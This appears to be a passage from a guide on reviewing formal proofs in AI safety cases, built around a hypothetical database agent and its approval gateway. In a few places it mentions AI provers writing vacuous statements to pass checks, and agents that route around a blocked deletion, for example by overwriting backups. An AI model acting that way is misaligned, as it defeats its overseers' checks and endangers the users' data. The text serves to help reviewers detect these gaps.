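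System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It starts from who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, analysts ask how it could lead to the hazard:

- **Someone fails to give it.** Nobody orders a fresh backup before a migration.
- **Someone gives it when they shouldn't.** The agent runs a migration on the live database instead of a test copy.
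- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The agent clears out old backups before checking the new one.
- **It stops too soon or goes on too long.** A backup stops halfway, and the agent treats it as complete.

These questions help find accidents in which every part works correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that these accidents often come from drawing the system boundary too narrowly. They cite a team that applied STPA to a prescription drug monitoring system and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. In the database example, an analyst who considered only the agent, the gateway and the database would miss the backup server.

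A fault tree can make guesses look like measurements, and STPA gives no probabilities. Neither method reveals a path to the hazard that nobody thinks of, so the reviewer should ask the people who run the database how they have lost data before, or nearly lost it.

### 2. Restate the theorem in plain words

Next the reviewer reads the formal statement and its definitions, and ignores the summary in the safety case. The gateway theorem might be:

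for every run, step i and command c: Executes(i, c) ∧ IsDelete(c) ⟹ Approved(j, c) for some earlier step j

A plain restatement has four parts:

| Part | Gateway theorem |
|---|---|
| Object | A mathematical model of the gateway program |
| Conditions | The gateway executes a command that counts as a deletion |
| Conclusion | Someone approved the same command earlier |
| Trusted base | The proof checker, the model of the gateway, the definitions of IsDelete and Approved, and the login system that identifies the approver |

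The table already raises two doubts. The theorem does not cover commands that reach the database by bypassing the gateway, such as those from a maintenance script with its own password. And "approved" means someone with the right login clicked a button, whether or not they understood the command.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses a similar method to check AI-written mathematics in Lean. One AI model reads a theorem with its comments removed and restates it in English, and a second compares the English with the original textbook formula. The comments are removed because they record what the writer meant, which may differ from what the formal text requires. A human reviewer can do the same by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the safety case to restate the theorem.

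For a Lean proof, the reviewer should also list what the proof takes on trust. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the proof command `native_decide` extends the trusted base from Lean's small kernel to its whole compiler. Known bugs in the compiler have allowed proofs of false statements. A developer can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, so a reviewer can check this in moments.

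Even an accurate restatement can hide a problem, because conditions that each look reasonable may contradict one another. Finding the contradiction usually requires a test.

### 3. Test what the statement rules out

The simplest test is to ask for one case that meets the theorem's conditions. For the gateway, that would be a run in which the agent requests a deletion, a person approves it and the gateway executes it. If the developers modelled the database as read-only, no such run exists and the theorem is vacuous.

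Software can run many of these checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over about 10,000 formal mathematics problems and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including theorems with conditions that can never be met. Many of the problems are variants of one another, so this count doesn't give an error rate.

**Vacuity detection.** A model checker is a program that tests a property against every reachable state of a model. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in any system that never makes a request. In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa proposed a way to detect this. They replaced part of the property with "false" and ran the model checker again:

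```
Original:  if a deletion runs, someone approved it earlier
Changed:   if a deletion runs, false
```

The changed version can pass only if no deletion ever runs in the model. If it passes, the original result does not depend on approvals.

Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. The figure comes from early runs on hardware at one company, so finished safety cases may well have a lower rate. But 20 per cent is high enough to justify checking for vacuous passes, which takes little effort.

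The 1997 method replaces only one part of each property. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi examined a multiplier circuit that had passed this check. They replaced, in turn, each element of a property requiring a valid output whenever an operation starts with valid inputs. Of the 24 changed versions, 20 still passed. When they investigated these, they found a missing input in the model and a possible overflow error in the circuit. The fuller check can also produce false alarms. On another model, it showed only that the same property could be worded more briefly.

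Mei and Douglas adapted the idea to Lean by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and rerunning the finished proof. If the proof still works, the theorem's conditions probably contradict one another. The check exposed a vacuous theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The textbook orders the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. No such list exists, because there is always another zero with a smaller real part. The English restatement had seemed faithful, and every other method in the comparison accepted the theorem.

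Their vacuity checks also raised many false alarms. In three collections from other researchers, 21 of the 39 statements the checks flagged were sound. The team had no finished proofs for two of those collections, so it could run only a simpler check for trivial proofs.

A prover may write vacuous statements to pass a check. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) therefore searches AI-written proofs for five known patterns, though this search misses any others. One of the five is a guard that is always false. In the gateway, this could be a setting that permanently turns deletions off in the model but not in the real program.

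Many checks on AI agents are ordinary commands or test suites, not formal properties. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that such checks have no equivalent of automatic vacuity detection. A reviewer has to break something on purpose and see whether the check fails.

**Planted faults.** A reviewer can test a proof by putting a fault into the program and trying to verify it again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification allows the fault. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) tested this on 794 programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. They made 118,458 altered versions, each with one small change. On average, a program's specifications rejected 82 per cent of the changes.

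A surviving change doesn't always mean that the specification is weak, because some changes have no effect on what the program does. The team examined 284 survivors by hand in eight hours:

| Explanation | Altered versions |
|---|---|
| The specification was too weak | 77 |
| The change made no difference to the program's behaviour | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 came from just five weak specifications. One was for a program that should return every item two lists have in common. A version that always returned nothing satisfied it, as in the earlier sorting example.

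Reviewers can also test a specification with an answer they know is wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which a program has to pair numbers that have no common factor above 1. An AI-written specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it would accept 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

Small random changes test whether the theorem describes the program well. To test whether it bears on the hazard, the reviewer should take faults from the fault tree:

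| Planted fault | Does the proof fail? |
|---|---|
| The gateway runs a deletion before the approval arrives | Yes |
| The gateway accepts an approval for a different command | Yes |
| The gateway lets the agent remove a whole table without approval | No |
| A migration cuts every customer note to 100 characters | No |
| The agent saves new files over the backups | No |

The third fault gets through because the definition of IsDelete covers DELETE, which removes rows in SQL (the usual language for database commands), but not DROP TABLE, which removes a table and everything in it. The developers can fix this by widening the definition. The last two faults don't involve deletion, so no definition of deletion would exclude them.

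### 4. Look for a case where the property holds and the data is lost

The reviewer now writes out the linking claim in full: "If no deletion runs without approval, customer records will not be lost for good." Then they assume that the property holds and follow each path in the fault tree to see whether the hazard can still occur. Faulty migration soon gives an example:

```
Day 1    The agent shortens the notes column to 100 characters.
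         The database cuts off the rest of every note.
Day 2    The nightly backup copies the shortened notes.
Day 31   The company discards its last good backup.
Day 45   A customer asks about a note, and nobody can restore it.
```

No deletion command runs, so the property holds throughout. This scenario refutes the linking claim as written. A reviewer can use the kinds of gap found in the earlier cases to think of other scenarios, such as one where two approved commands are harmless separately but destroy records together.

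Failing to find a scenario is much weaker evidence, because an expert in formal proof might never think of the migration that a database administrator might think of within minutes.

**Kinds of defeater.** Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, sorts defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. In Goodenough's example, engineers claim that a system is reliable because static analysis, which examines code without running it, has found no coding errors:

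| Defeater | Target | Static analysis | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The code contains an error that static analysis can detect | The agent has already lost records for good in a trial |
| Undermining | The evidence | The analysis overlooked some errors | The proof is about an older version of the gateway |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Other kinds of error, such as bad timing, make the system fail | A migration can destroy records without deleting them |

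A relevance gap is an undercutting defeater, so rechecking the proof doesn't answer it.

Writers use these terms differently. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) applies "undercutting" to any case where the evidence is inadequate for the confidence required, so a reviewer should describe the doubt rather than rely on the label. The manifesto also compares defeaters to hazards, since engineers have to search for both systematically. Checklists can help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) compiles one from public safety cases but leaves testing it with users to future work.

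**Recording them.** Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. A reviewer who uses it adds each defeater to the diagram of the argument and points it at the part in doubt:

```
CLAIM: Customer records will not be lost for good       UNSUPPORTED
 |
 +-- Step: records are safe if no deletion runs without approval
 |     ^
 |     +-- DEFEATER: a migration can destroy records    SUSTAINED
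 |           +-- Evidence: trial migration on a test copy
 |
 +-- Proof: no deletion runs without approval
```

The trial migration confirms the defeater, so it is "sustained". Bloomfield and Rushby mark the claim as unsupported but not false, because a gap in the argument doesn't mean the company will lose data. The claim is also unsupported before anyone investigates the defeater. If the developers show that the database rejects any migration that would shorten a note, they refute this defeater and the claim is supported again. The refuted defeater can stay in the diagram, where it may save a later reviewer from raising the same doubt.

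The developers can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if its risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small doubts can add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable but not 100. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, and recommends addressing the most significant defeaters first. For the database, the developers would start with the migration, which carries half the risk.

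Other teams keep the safety argument short and put their doubts in a separate confidence argument, which explains why each important step deserves trust. This makes the main argument easier to read, but a manager who reads only that part will see a proof beneath a claim and no sign that anyone disputes the connection between them. A relevance gap is therefore better shown in the main diagram, which is where *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows an assessor's undercutting defeaters.

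### 5. Remove the proof and estimate the risk again

If a proof is relevant, taking it out of the safety case should raise the estimated risk. Ideally, one person estimates the risk using the full safety case, and another does so using a copy without the proof. If the same person does both, the first estimate is likely to influence the second.

They should estimate each path separately. Few people can tell 0.0020 a month from 0.0018, but they can judge whether a proof about deletions makes a bad migration less likely. Separate estimates also show when a proof has merely impressed someone. A reader of the full safety case who puts the total at 0.0005 has to explain which of the other three paths the proof made less likely.

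Removing the gateway proof raises the best possible estimate of the chance of data loss in a given month from 0.0018 to 0.0020. Equivalently, the proof raises the odds against data loss from 499:1 to about 555:1. On Good and Turing's measure, which takes the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, this improvement scores 0.05. Reaching the target odds of 9,999:1 would take a score of 1.3, so the proof isn't quite irrelevant, but it provides very little of what the company needs.

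The test can make a useful proof look worthless. Suppose the database's own permissions also block unapproved deletions. Removing either protection alone changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both makes those deletions possible again. The reviewer should also remove evidence in groups.

Confidence scores are a poor substitute for judging the hazard. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier methods multiplied the confidence in all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument:

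```
With the proof:      0.95 x 0.90 x 0.99 = 0.846
Without the proof:   0.95 x 0.90        = 0.855
```

Removing a proof that deserves 99 per cent confidence raises the score, whether or not the proof is relevant. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this problem, but replied that an argument that loses a branch usually needs repair, which changes the other numbers. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use, in favour of newer methods that account for how each subclaim supports the claim above it.

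### 6. Give credit only for the paths the proof closes

The reviewer can now calculate how much the proof could reduce the risk. Assume that the developers have widened the definition of deletion, and that approvers stop every wrong one:

| Path | Monthly risk without the proof | Monthly risk with the proof, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Faulty migration | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
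| Overwritten backups | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Leaked credentials | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Total | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |

The result is still 18 times the target, and each of the three open paths exceeds the target by itself. More generally, if sᵢ is a path's share of the risk and cᵢ is the fraction of that path which the evidence closes, then

new risk = old risk × (1 − Σ sᵢcᵢ)

If approvers catch only 80 per cent of wrong deletions, the new risk is 0.002 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.00184. To reach 0.0001, the company has to remove 95 per cent of the original 0.002 risk.

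The fault tree also suggests a better theorem. Each of the four paths leads to permanent loss only if the backups also fail, so a proof that nothing can alter or remove a backup during its first year would be relevant to all of them. If such backups let the company recover the records in 96 per cent of the cases where the loss would otherwise be permanent, the risk would fall to 0.00008, which meets the target. The company would still need evidence that the backups are complete and that staff can restore them.

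**Uncertain shares.** Nobody knows the shares exactly, so the reviewer should see whether the conclusion survives if they are wrong:

| Direct deletion's share of the risk | Monthly risk with the proof, at best |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0018 |
| 30% | 0.0014 |
| 60% | 0.0008 |
| 95% | 0.0001 |

The proof is enough only if direct deletion accounts for at least 95 per cent of the risk, so a reviewer can confidently reject the claim even if they can't tell whether the share is 5 or 30 per cent.

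The estimate of total risk may also be wrong. With a 10 per cent share, the proof changes whether the company meets the target only if the original risk was between 0.000100 and 0.000111 a month. Below that range the company meets the target without the proof, and above it the proof isn't enough. If a conclusion changes within the plausible range, the reviewer should report the range and ask for better data.

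**Risk that moves to another path.** These calculations assume that blocking one path doesn't change the risk from the others, but an agent that can't delete something may try another way. For example, if it has to free disk space and the approver takes hours to reply, it might overwrite some old backups instead.

In the example, the agent made a wrong deletion in 2 per cent of months, and only 1 per cent of those led to permanent loss. If a quarter of the blocked deletions become overwritten backups, and 10 per cent of these end in permanent loss, the added risk is

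0.02 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0005

and the total rises from 0.0018 to 0.0023. The company would then be worse off than without the approval rule, although the theorem is still true. Agents in the study of customer transactions described earlier did find other unsafe routes when a checker blocked them. A reviewer can look for this by running the agent on a test copy, refusing or delaying its deletions, and recording what it does next.

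### What to write in the finding

A finding such as "the proof is inadequate" invites the developers to check the proof again. It is more useful to accept the proof and state exactly how far it reaches:

```
PROPERTY   No DELETE or DROP TABLE command passes through gateway
           version 2.3 without earlier approval of the same command.
HAZARD     Customer records are gone and nobody can restore them.
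CREDIT     Closes direct deletion at best, about 10% of the risk.
SCENARIO   A migration shortens notes, and the good backups expire
           after 30 days.
EFFECT     0.0020 a month falls to 0.0018 at best. Target: 0.0001.
ASSUMES    Approvers read each command. The agent does not turn to
           other ways of freeing space.
NEEDED     Evidence on migrations, backups and credentials.
```

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording how serious each defeater is, the reasons for it and the assumptions behind it. The reasons matter most when somebody dismisses a defeater, since a later reviewer may want to check that decision. If the assumptions are written down, people can see when a change in circumstances calls for a new assessment.

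For the database agent, any of these changes should reopen the finding:

- The company gives the agent a new tool, such as access to the backup server.
- It keeps backups for seven days instead of 30.
- Approval requests rise from five a day to 500, so people stop reading them.
- A database upgrade adds another command that removes data.
- The company replaces or updates the AI model behind the agent.
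- Staff lose data or narrowly avoid losing it.

A model update is easy to overlook because the theorem is about the gateway and remains true. But a new model may run more migrations or try harder to get around a refusal, which would change the shares. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The database company should ask its supplier to announce updates and repeat the tests regularly in case the supplier doesn't.

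### Access and independence

Someone who has only the safety case can describe the hazard, look for scenarios and estimate the credit. The other checks require more:

| Check | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Restating the theorem | The formal statement and every definition it uses |
| Detecting vacuity and planting faults | The model, the program's source code, the proof files and the tools to run them |
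| Matching the proof to the real system | The version and settings of the gateway in use |
| Estimating the paths | Incident records and time with the people who run the database |
| Testing whether risk moves | The agent and a realistic copy of the database |

The developers shouldn't choose the planted faults, because they are likely to pick ones they had in mind when they wrote the specification. For the same reason, whoever describes the hazard shouldn't have worked on the proof. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties could examine AI safety cases. An outside reviewer still needs the right to report an unwelcome finding without losing the contract.

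Two people should do the review separately before comparing notes, since reviewers of the same safety case can find largely different faults. For the database, one should be able to read formal specifications, and the other should have experience restoring lost data.
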